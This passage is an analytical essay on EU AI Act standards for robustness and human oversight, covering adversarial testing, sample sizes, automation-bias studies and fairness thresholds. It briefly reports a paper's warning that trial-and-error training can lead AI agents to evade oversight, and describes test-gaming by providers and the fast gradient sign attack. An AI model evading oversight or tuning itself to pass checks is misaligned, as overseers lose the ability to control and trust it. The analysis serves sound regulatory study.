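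Formal proofs can still be useful when a system has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, such as temperature and pressure. Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* shows that JTC 21 considered adopting Part 2 unchanged, but the committee had not done so when Tamponi and colleagues wrote.

### Testing against named disturbances

The draft of Part 3, on statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025), comes closer to what a general robustness standard could require. The organisation first describes the system's domain (the inputs it is meant to handle). It then lists the disturbances the system should withstand, such as background noise in speech or changes in lighting, and chooses a measure and a threshold. It must test each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. After release it must regularly collect new data from real use and test against the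 same thresholds, more often if the risk is high.

The draft describes two main ways to score a test. The first measures how far performance drops under the disturbance. The second counts individual failures. For example, a tester can swap neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors, then count how often the system changes its answer. Nobody has to label the correct answers for the second method, so large tests take less work.

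A limit only on the drop in accuracy can favour a poor system. If one system falls from 98% accuracy to 95% in fog and another falls from 60% to 59%, the second counts as more robust under the draft because its drop is smaller. A clause would also need to set a minimum accuracy in fog.

The draft gives no thresholds or sample sizes. The organisation must set the threshold before the assessment and justify it by the task, the context and existing good practice. However, an organisation that has not set a threshold at the outset may define one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". It can therefore measure its system first and then set the threshold just below the result. This is a process requirement in the form of a performance test, and the lack of a required result would seem to be a fault under the Commission's 2016 guidance.

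AESIA's guide has a similar weakness. In one of its examples, the provider of a system that detects false reports randomly changes 5% of the words in each report from its test data, then checks whether the system treats the new versions the same way. This test is easy to repeat, but changing one word can change what a report alleges, and then the system ought to respond differently. If a system isn't robust enough, the guide lets the provider rethink the experiment or change how it collects the data, and repeat the process until the system reaches the goal. A provider could therefore reach the goal by changing the test instead of improving the system.

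### Changed data and deliberate attacks

Some failures occur because people use a system with a different population from the one it was built for, even though no single input is disturbed. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany and then used with Austrian speakers. Users can learn what to expect in Austria if the recogniser is tested on Austrian speech, but such testing doesn't mean that the provider designed it for use there.

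Deliberate attacks need another kind of test. A standard technique, the fast gradient sign method, calculates for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would increase the system's error, and then changes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

L is the system's error, and its gradient, ∇L, is how the error changes with each pixel. In the loan example, the method would lower the income score and raise the debt score, which is the worst case in the proof above. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the direction at each one.

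A test of this kind can expose weaknesses but can't prove that a system is strong, because a better attack may exist. Average failure rates also mean much less here. If one input in 1,000 fools the system, ordinary users will rarely meet it, but an attacker will look for it and use it every time. Article 15 places such "adversarial examples" in its paragraph on cybersecurity, while the ISO/IEC draft treats resistance to them as part of robustness. JTC 21 will have to make sure that the subject isn't left out of both its robustness and its cybersecurity standards.

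Tamponi and colleagues show how much the right test depends on the use by comparing two studies of disease detection. Both used the same general type of neural network. In the first, researchers looking for kidney cancer in tissue slides tried six kinds of attack at three strengths. In the second, researchers looking for signs of tuberculosis trained their network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A system could do well in either test and fail the other.

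### From "appropriate" to a number

A standard for a single use can be much more exact. Take a camera system that raises an alarm when a vehicle stops in a road tunnel, so that operators can close it before another vehicle hits the first. A robustness clause for this system might contain the following requirements, with invented figures:

| Part of the clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Disturbance | Dirt on the lens that halves the contrast of a specified test chart |
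| Metric | Share of stopped vehicles for which no alarm sounds within 10 seconds |
| Threshold | Below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
| Sample | 3,000 independent stops, drawn at random by a laboratory from tunnels that the provider did not use in development, with no misses |
| False alarms | No more than one per camera per week with the same dirt |

The last row is necessary because a system that sounded the alarm constantly would never miss a vehicle.

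The sample size comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The same formula gave 299 trials for inspecting pacemakers.

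A test that allows no misses will fail some good systems. A system that missed only 1 stop in 10,000 would still fail the 3,000-trial test about a quarter of the time. Allowing one miss in 4,750 trials gives the public the same protection, and the good system would pass 92% of the time. Testing combinations of disturbances also quickly increases the number of trials. Four disturbances and every pair of them make ten conditions, which require 30,000 trials at 3,000 each.

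This is a lot of testing, but it is more practical for software than for most products. A laboratory could run 30,000 recordings overnight before every release, but it could not drop 30,000 helmets on an anvil each time. Collecting the recordings would be the main expense. Vehicles rarely stop in tunnels, so the laboratory would probably have to stage some stops and add artificial dirt to others, and it would need evidence that artificial dirt affects the system as real dirt does.

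### When the guarantee lapses

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If a laboratory took 100 images from each of 30 videos, it would have 3,000 images, but the system might succeed or fail on all the images from a video together. The sample would then be worth only about 30 trials, and even if the system had no failures in the test, its true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

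It also depends on counting every attempt. A system that misses exactly 1 stop in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If a provider submitted 14 equally bad versions, each tested on a fresh sample, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass. The clause should therefore require the provider to report failed attempts, and the laboratory to demand a larger sample after each failure.

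Above all, the vehicles in the tunnel must resemble those in the test. Suppose the system never misses a car but misses one stopped motorcycle in 50. If motorcycles make up 1% of the test sample, the overall failure rate is 1 in 5,000, which is within the limit. If they make up 20% of the tunnel's traffic, the rate there is 1 in 250, four times the limit, so the guarantee no longer holds even though the system is the same.

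The drafters could set a separate limit for motorcycles, which would take another 3,000 trials, but they can do this only for groups they think of. The ISO/IEC draft's requirement to retest with data from real use is a better safeguard for the groups they miss. That requirement would also have to cover changes to equipment, because moving a network to different hardware can change the precision of its arithmetic and therefore some of its answers.

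### Standards for each context

The tunnel clause would be useless for recruitment software. Tamponi and colleagues address this problem, arguing that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so an assessor has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. Both choices depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

They propose a general standard that would supply common principles and terms. Standards for each domain would then list the likely disturbances, trace their causes and link them to tests at each stage of development. The standards bodies would also maintain a public repository of good practice, where providers could propose new methods and share experience between editions of the standards. The repository would point to suitable benchmarks and to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an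 authority's supervision.

The general idea is sound, and there is a precedent in type C standards, which each cover one kind of machine. It would also supply the sector "profiles" that Bisconti and Galisai want. Listing the disturbances would give providers much less freedom to choose an easy test, even before anyone agreed on a pass mark.

The repository is less convincing as a source of requirements. Its entries would only be informative, so they would give no presumption of conformity unless they went through the slow procedure that the repository is meant to avoid. Providers would also have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass. Domain standards would need experts to write them, and JTC 21 struggled to find enough for one general draft. The closest it has to a specialised text is a draft on evaluating computer vision systems, listed by DIN, which deals with accuracy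 and covers a technology rather than a use.

If the committee can write only a few domain standards, it should start where a wrong answer injures people quickly and experts already agree on the main disturbances. The tunnel camera is a better candidate than recruitment software because everyone accepts that the camera should detect a stopped car through dirt, but people disagree about which changes to a CV should not affect the decision.

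### Tuning a system to the test

Providers may build systems that meet a precise clause without becoming more robust. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "specification overfitting" for systems optimised so heavily for a specified measure that the broader requirement or the main task suffers. For instance, a provider could train the tunnel system on thousands of images with artificial dirt, and the result might cope well with artificial dirt but do worse than before with clean lenses or headlight glare.

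Roth and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes, without saying so, that each requirement has a metric that measures it accurately and that changing a system to satisfy the metric does not harm its overall performance. They surveyed 74 research papers on such metrics, published up to mid-2023 and mostly about properties like fairness and robustness. In 62 of the papers, the researchers tried to improve a system's score, but they studied the effect on other measures in only 48. Fifty-nine papers contained no advice on how developers should use the metric. The survey shows that researchers pay too little attention to the problem, but it does not measure how often the problem harms anyone.

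Every product test carries some of this risk (the hip simulators, for example, assumed a well-placed implant), but the risk is greater for AI. To satisfy the formula for light curtains, a maker has to move the curtain further from the press or make the press stop sooner, and either change protects the worker's hand. But an AI provider can raise a test score by making the system better at recognising that test.

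The remedy is to keep the test data from providers. A harmonised standard can't contain a secret test set, because anyone may now ask the Commission for access to the text. But it can set out the method and the pass mark, and require an independent laboratory to collect fresh data for each assessment. The clause should also set minimum scores for clean inputs and for a few disturbances that the laboratory chooses after the provider has submitted the system. This would make the test less predictable, which providers would dislike, and the laboratory would have to choose the disturbances from a published range to keep the test fair.

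Leaving out the number doesn't solve the problem, because a provider that chooses its own metric can pick one its system already does well on.

### General-purpose models and agents

A tunnel camera has one task and a limited range of inputs. A general-purpose model can answer questions or write programs on almost any subject, so nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people might ask it. But when a recruiter uses such a model to screen applicants, the range of inputs is narrow enough for a laboratory to sample.

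Consistency is a harder problem, because these models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model decides an application correctly on 98% of tries, and each try is independent. It will be right ten times in a row only about 82% of the time. Testing each application once would reveal the 98% accuracy but not the inconsistency.

A clause for recruitment software built on a general-purpose model could therefore require repeated runs. A laboratory would take 3,000 applications, make a second version of each with an irrelevant change, such as a different page layout, and run both versions through the software several times. The clause would limit how often the decision changed. Repeated runs would also show whether the software occasionally rejects good applicants at random or rejects the same few every time, which a single run can't show.

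Agents, which take a series of actions without waiting for instructions, are harder because each action changes the situation for the next. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 steps will finish a 1,000-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. The ISO/IEC draft uses the term "reachability" for whether a sequence of actions can lead an agent into a particular state, such as a dangerous one. It restricts statistical tests of reachability to systems with a small enough range of outputs, and warns that these tests can miss some of the sequences that lead to the state. An agent that can write any email or run any program is well outside that limit.

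A laboratory could still run such an agent 3,000 times in a realistic simulation and count how often it ended in a forbidden state, such as having deleted an applicant's file. The result would be valid for that simulation and that version of the model. Design requirements offer more protection against rarer or unforeseen failures. For example, a standard could require that the agent have no permission to delete files, which would remove the need to estimate how often it would try.

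### How robustness clauses score

The ISO/IEC draft fails the test of arbitrary choice, because two competent engineers could follow it and choose different disturbances, measures and thresholds for the same product. A clause like the one for the tunnel passes, but it covers only one use. A robustness standard for every sector can therefore pass only if other standards supply the numbers.

AI could do best on the question of reproducible testing. Laboratories that use the same version of the system, the same data and the same number of runs should get nearly the same result, and large tests are easy to repeat. The ISO/IEC draft helps by requiring organisations to document how they obtained their data, but it sets no minimum sample size, so a provider could call a system robust after 50 trials.

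Passing is weakest as evidence of safety in use. A formal proof covers changes that are mostly unlike real ones, and a statistical result holds only while conditions resemble the test. Neither guarantees that the system would withstand a clever attacker. The tunnel test would still be useful, because dirty lenses do cause missed alarms. But operators would have to report those misses before anyone could know how well the test predicts them.

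A provider that chooses its own threshold can pick one that its system meets, so failing has few consequences. A fixed threshold would matter most for biometric software, because a provider that failed would have to go to a notified body. Even if JTC 21 can't agree on any thresholds, it could make failure more meaningful by requiring providers to record their own before testing and to disclose every test the system fails.

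## Can a standard make human oversight effective?

A laboratory can test a tunnel camera without involving the people who will use it, but it can't test human oversight that way, because oversight is something a person does with a system. That person works for the customer, gets tired and may soon leave the job. An oversight standard sets requirements for the product, and its writers hope these will change how people use it.

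### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the AI Act's text that includes the 2026 amendments, begins by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

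Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples here are invented and concern software that ranks job applicants.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it reads German CVs better than Polish ones, and notice a sudden rise in rejections |
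| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Remember that a low score can look more convincing than it should |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 70 is a rank among applicants, not a 70% chance of doing the job well |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone the software rejected |
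| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt the screening before more rejection letters go out |

An inspector can test an override function or a stop button, but understanding and awareness are much harder to inspect because they are states of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to print a warning. They argue that just printing one would not be enough, because the article requires effective oversight, and a provider can't know whether oversight is effective if it never checks whether the warning works. Their reading seems the better one, but the wording gives providers some room to argue otherwise.

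Paragraph 5 adds that an organisation using remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are some of the most important uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

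The word "separately" matters. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 16% of them. If the same blurred photograph misleads both, or one can see the other's answer, the figure could stay close to 40%.

### The maker's duties and the user's duties

Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Article 14 requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

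This division doesn't match the causes of automation bias very well. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training, the work environment and whether reviewers are accountable for the outcome. The deployer controls most of these, yet only the provider's article mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have a matching duty for the causes they control. This is plausible, but it depends on reading the two articles together.

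A harmonised standard for Article 14 applies to the provider of an AI system, so it can't make a bank that uses the system hire more reviewers. But it can affect the bank indirectly, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use. If the standard required those instructions to state how many cases a person can properly review in an hour, a bank that demanded three times as many would not be following them, and an authority could prove it from the bank's own records.

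### What is in the draft standard?

CEN's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for comment in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026. It covers organisations in every sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The British consultation page shows four comments. Under the October 2025 measures, CEN-CENELEC can leave such comments for the next version if the draft passes its enquiry vote. A draft that fails has to go through the longer process, as the quality management draft did after it received 1,288 comments, ETUC reports.

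The contents list published with CEN's draft shows that oversight starts from the risk assessment. The provider identifies risk scenarios, considers the "reaction timeframe", and selects and documents its measures. Other clauses cover overload and cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. The three categories of measures are reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. These categories are useful because someone who audits last week's rejections needs different tools from someone who must close a tunnel within seconds.

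Other clauses cover the functions named in Article 14, with separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. A clause on measures left to the deployer includes "limitations on residual risk". If the content matches that heading, the clause could stop a provider from leaving a serious hazard in the product and telling the customer to watch for it.

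The section on biometric identification looks the most concrete. It requires technical means to prevent unreviewed matches from getting through, and it has clauses on keeping the reviewers independent and on the competency they must have. The Commission's checklist prohibits competency requirements, although here the Act itself requires competent people.

It is less clear whether the draft requires a tested result. It has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", separate from the one on awareness, so the drafters have gone further than a printed warning. But the contents list doesn't mention a pass mark. Both clauses and the next subject, the interpretation of outputs, start on page 21, which leaves little room to describe an experiment with human participants, including the task, the sample and the result to achieve. Most likely, the provider designs the test and decides what counts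 as passing. The draft would then combine checkable functions with a documented design, and leave the reviewers' performance to the provider.

### ISO/IEC 42105: guidance for everyone

The international committee on AI is working on its own document, ISO/IEC 42105. ISO/IEC (2025) describe it as guidance for all types of organisation on human control and monitoring throughout a system's life cycle. It extends ISO/IEC (2024), a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. The ballot on the draft ran from November 2025 to February 2026.

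The guidance has a wider audience, so an employer that buys recruitment software can apply it directly to its own staffing, whereas prEN 18229-3 affects that staffing only through the provider. But the guidance makes recommendations rather than setting requirements that an organisation could fail, and following it gives no presumption of conformity. It could still help a deployer work out what "necessary support" for its reviewers means in practice.

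### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Psychologists have studied this question in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students monitor simulated flight instruments, some with an automated aid. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

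Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

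*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial shows that a certificate of training is poor evidence that someone will notice a mistake, though it doesn't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done, since every doctor had the training.

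Unlike some other studies, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert giving the same advice. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. The finding offers little reassurance to a person whose benefits depend on the decision, because a reviewer who defers to any confident adviser will also defer to the software.

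*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of people or AI alone (an effect of −0.23 standard deviations). Adding AI tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

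### A thousand decisions

Human reviewers can introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. If reviewers correct 60% of the wrong decisions but also overturn 2% of the correct ones, they fix 12 errors and introduce about 20, which raises the total from 20 to about 28.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| The system's errors that remain | 20 | 8 |
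| Errors the reviewers add | 0 | About 20 |
| Total | 20 | About 28 |

The reviewers correct 12 errors but add 19.6 by wrongly changing 2% of the 980 correct decisions. Each reviewer could honestly report catching most of the system's mistakes, yet the applicants would be worse off than with no review.

If p is the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only if:

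c × p > f × (1 − p)

If a system errs in 2% of cases and reviewers correct 60% of its errors, review reduces the total only if they wrongly change fewer than about 1.2% of its correct outputs. If the system made 100 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 20, the same reviewers would correct 60 and add 18, and the total would fall from 100 to 58. The same reviewers can therefore improve the results of a poor system but worsen those of a good one, much as the meta-analysis suggests.

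A performance requirement on oversight would therefore have to set a minimum catch rate and a maximum rate of wrongly overturned decisions. A catch rate alone would reward reviewers who overturn everything. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar incentive in Article 14, which mentions the danger of trusting the machine too much but not of trusting it too little. The requirement would also have to specify how often the system errs in the test, how long reviewers have for each case, and how much training they have. If one kind of error does more harm, it should count for more. For example, a doctor might accept ten unnecessary follow-up scans to find one more tumour.

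The test would need to be large. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 errors, their true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%, with 95% confidence. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the test would need about 18,500 decisions to include that many. At two minutes per decision, the reviewers would need more than 600 hours in total, or about 15 hours each for a panel of 40.

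Planting more errors saves time but makes the test easier, because a reviewer who expects frequent errors will be more alert than one who has seen none for days. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in images made to resemble baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

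A stop button is useful only once somebody has noticed a problem, so it would not help the reviewers in the example catch the eight errors they miss. The button also stops all the decisions, including the 98% that are correct, so a reviewer will hesitate to press it over a single doubtful case. Stopping the system isn't always safe either. If recruitment software is stopped the day before a deadline, people whose applications it has not yet processed may lose their chance at the job.

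### Checklists or experiments?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to assess oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had training, or researchers can watch people oversee the system and count the errors they detect. The checklist is cheap, but an auditor who relies on it may certify oversight that doesn't work. The experiment measures how well oversight works, but it takes money and expertise, and its result may not apply to another workplace or a new version of the software.

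They worry that without concrete, testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. They propose combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. This is sensible, but for the riskiest uses it would be better to put the burden of proof on the provider. If its safety case relies on a human reviewer, it should have to show that reviewers catch errors, just as a press maker that relies on a light curtain has to measure how fast the press stops.

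Continuous testing can be practical. Airports already insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and record whether the screener notices, a technique called threat image projection. A deployer could similarly insert fictional job applications that contain known errors and record whether the reviewer notices. The provider would have to build this function into the system, and a standard could require that.

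Some cases have no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider whose hiring software should select each group at 80% or more of the rate of the most successful group. If it picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's own threshold for fairness. The employer may still reasonably conclude that the process was fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. A reviewer who leaves the software's selection unchanged may therefore be biased towards the software or may be right.

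Automation bias is also hard to prove after the event, because one bad decision rarely shows that bias caused it. They therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses and on records such as the time spent on each decision. If the log shows that a recruiter confirmed 300 rejections in five minutes, a court would not need an expert to conclude that the recruiter barely reviewed them.

### Does oversight only move the blame?

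Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. The blame for failures then falls on the front-line worker instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that any proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

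Design and training can measurably change what reviewers do. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 participants, in which those who had experienced a decision aid's failures in training checked its later advice more thoroughly. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that slow people down, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants also liked them least, so a provider that competes on ease of use has little reason to offer them voluntarily.

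The wording of a warning also matters. In *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), people checked more when told about possible system errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students held accountable for accuracy made fewer errors. Having to explain a decision may work better than reading that one is responsible for it.

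Even a little extra work can undermine human oversight. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Many workplaces similarly make rejection more work, requiring a form to reject the machine's answer but only one click to approve it.

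Green's criticism is convincing against a rule that merely requires a person to be present, but weaker against one that requires specific, tested features. Several of these findings could be turned into good clauses. A standard could require the software to withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, or to make overriding a recommendation no more work than accepting it. Anyone can check both by opening the program. Neither guarantees that reviewers will catch a particular share of errors, and the experiments were mostly short and artificial. But such clauses put the duty on the company that designs the interface, which makes it harder to blame the reviewer.

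### When the system is faster than its reviewer

All of this assumes that a person has time to look, but an AI agent may not wait for approval of each step. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that any standard for Article 14 must address the resulting gap in oversight. They also warn that training by trial and error can lead an agent to evade oversight. Bisconti, who co-wrote the paper, was the editor of the trustworthiness draft in 2024, so the drafters presumably know about the problem.

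If an agent takes ten actions a second and a person needs 30 seconds to check one, the person can check one action in 300. More training won't close that gap. People can instead set limits in advance, approve or reject each irreversible action, and review a sample of the rest afterwards. The Act's recitals, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, already mention built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

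The light-curtain formula offers a model for a testable clause. For an agent, the equivalent of the distance a hand travels before the press stops is how much the agent can do before a person reacts:

actions before the stop = actions per second × (time to notice + time to stop)

If an agent sends ten rejection letters a second and its overseer needs 20 seconds to notice a fault and halt it, 200 letters will have gone out. If the system holds every letter for an hour before sending it, the overseer can stop them all. A standard could limit the number of irreversible actions a system may take within the overseer's reaction time, and a laboratory could test this without measuring anyone's attention. Such a limit would fit naturally in the draft's clauses on reaction timeframes and on the infeasibility of real-time intervention. It would still depend on an honest estimate of how long people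 take to notice a fault, which may be weeks for a subtle error.

### Oversight clauses and the four questions

Arbitrary choice is a problem for only part of Article 14. A standard can state exactly what an override function must do and how two reviewers must remain independent. The terms "aware" and "properly understand" leave much more to the provider's judgment, and a clause on testing for automation bias will leave just as much if the provider chooses the test and the pass mark.

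Outsiders can easily verify the oversight functions. They can also repeat an experiment with reviewers, but a second panel will never perform exactly like the first, so the standard would have to specify the sample and the margin of error. The result would be less repeatable than a software test but far more informative than a training certificate.

Oversight functions such as a stop button are, by themselves, a poor guide to whether a system is safe in use. A stop button can work perfectly and the person overseeing the system may still not use it correctly, just as medical alarms played the right notes to nurses who couldn't identify them. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors and overturn them would predict safety much better, provided that the deployer gives its reviewers about as much time as they had in the test.

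As with robustness, failure has the most serious consequences for providers of biometric systems. The deployer may have caused the failure by overloading its reviewers, but deployers don't apply the standard, and an authority would have to pursue the deployer separately under Article 26.

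## Who should decide questions of rights and acceptable risk?

A testable clause for an AI system needs a numerical limit, such as the share of stopped vehicles a tunnel camera may miss or the share of correct decisions a reviewer may overturn. Engineers can measure both rates, but critics of the AI Act's method doubt that a standards committee should set the limits, especially when the harm is to someone's rights.

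EU product laws mostly protect health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. There is a partial precedent in the EU's 2014 law on radio equipment, which lets the Commission require connected devices to protect their users' privacy, although *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) calls the AI Act's protection of rights unprecedented in laws that follow the New Legislative Framework. In January 2025 the Commission cited standards for the privacy requirement on radio equipment, but it restricted the citation, partly because a device could meet the standards even if its user never set a password. A tester can easily check for a password, but most of the rights in the AI Act have no comparable feature to check.

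Critics also object to how general the AI standards are. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that toy makers have separate standards for trampolines, chemistry sets and board games based on smell. JTC 21's main standards have to serve hiring, policing and credit.

### What a bias threshold decides

Suppose a bank uses software to approve loans, and two groups of 1,000 people apply. In group A, 800 would repay a loan, and in group B, 600 would. The software has the same error rates for both groups, approving 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

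| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 80 |
| Total approved | 760 | 620 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 5% | 13% |

Group B's approval rate is about 82% of group A's. The software would pass a standard that required at least 80%, a rule of thumb from US employment law, and fail one that required 90%.

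To reach 90%, the bank could approve 64 more people in group B. Only 60 of the 380 people it rejected there would repay, so if it chose at random, about 54 of the 64 would default. The bank would lose money, and those borrowers would have debts they couldn't pay. Alternatively, it could approve 72 fewer people in group A, most of whom would have repaid.

An engineer can calculate these consequences, but the calculation doesn't show whether 80% or 90% is right. That depends on how much a more equal result is worth to society, who should pay for it, and why fewer people in group B would repay. If the reason is that employers underpaid them for years, a bank that treats both groups identically will pass on the old discrimination.

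The drafters would also have to choose which rates to compare. The software gives the groups equal error rates, but different approval rates and different default rates among approved borrowers. Because the groups repay at different rates, no useful but imperfect software could make all three equal.

The best measure also changes with the use. For police face recognition, the main question is how often the software wrongly matches innocent people from each group. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one, with a system for detecting shoplifters, whose operator may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. The shop benefits from that choice, while innocent customers put up with the false alarms.

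### Did earlier standards avoid such choices?

Standards bodies already make value judgements about acceptable risk. EN 556-1 allows a one-in-a-million chance of a living microbe on a sterile device, which reflects a judgement that a lower chance is not worth the extra treatment. The limit of 65 newtons on a robot's contact with a person's face also reflects a judgement about how much discomfort a worker should accept. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledge that even technical safety standards involve value-laden choices about acceptable risk. If private bodies could not make such choices, much of the EU's system for machinery and medical devices would have to change too.

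But the older choices were usually easier. Nearly everyone agrees that a press should not crush a worker's hand, while people who understand the loan figures can still disagree about whether they are fair. Moving a light curtain further from a press protects every worker who uses it, though it slows the work and takes up more space. A stricter bias threshold may help one applicant by turning another away.

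Mistakes in a safety standard are also easier to discover. When an excavator runs over a worker, there is an accident to investigate. A rejected loan applicant sees only their own rejection, and any pattern appears only in the figures for thousands of applicants, which the bank holds.

The difference is a matter of degree, because safety limits can also protect some people better than others. The robot pressure limits, for example, came from tests on healthy adults. Some AI requirements are also close to traditional safety engineering. A committee of engineers can reasonably set the miss rate for a tunnel camera, since all drivers benefit from a working alarm, but it is much less suited to deciding how equal a bank's approvals must be.

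### Has the decision moved to private bodies?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". Companies often can't apply the essential requirements directly, and following a standard is cheaper and safer than interpreting the law themselves. The European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards. They also doubt that existing efforts at inclusion will reach the communities AI affects, most of which have no experience of standardisation and may have no organisation at EU level to speak for them.

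Events have partly confirmed this, since lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements largely because the standards were late. However, the public drafts set few rules about rights. Parliament left the standards bodies to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and their risk management draft, prEN 18228, leaves that decision to the provider. A company that sells loan software may therefore decide how much inequality is acceptable in its own product.

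### Can rights experts help to write standards?

Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer member of France's AI standards committee, thinks standards should deal with rights. She argues that whether a system violates a right depends on the case, but a provider has to design the system before a court has heard any case about it. A standard could give engineers a method for working out which rights the system affects, how it might infringe them and how to reduce that risk.

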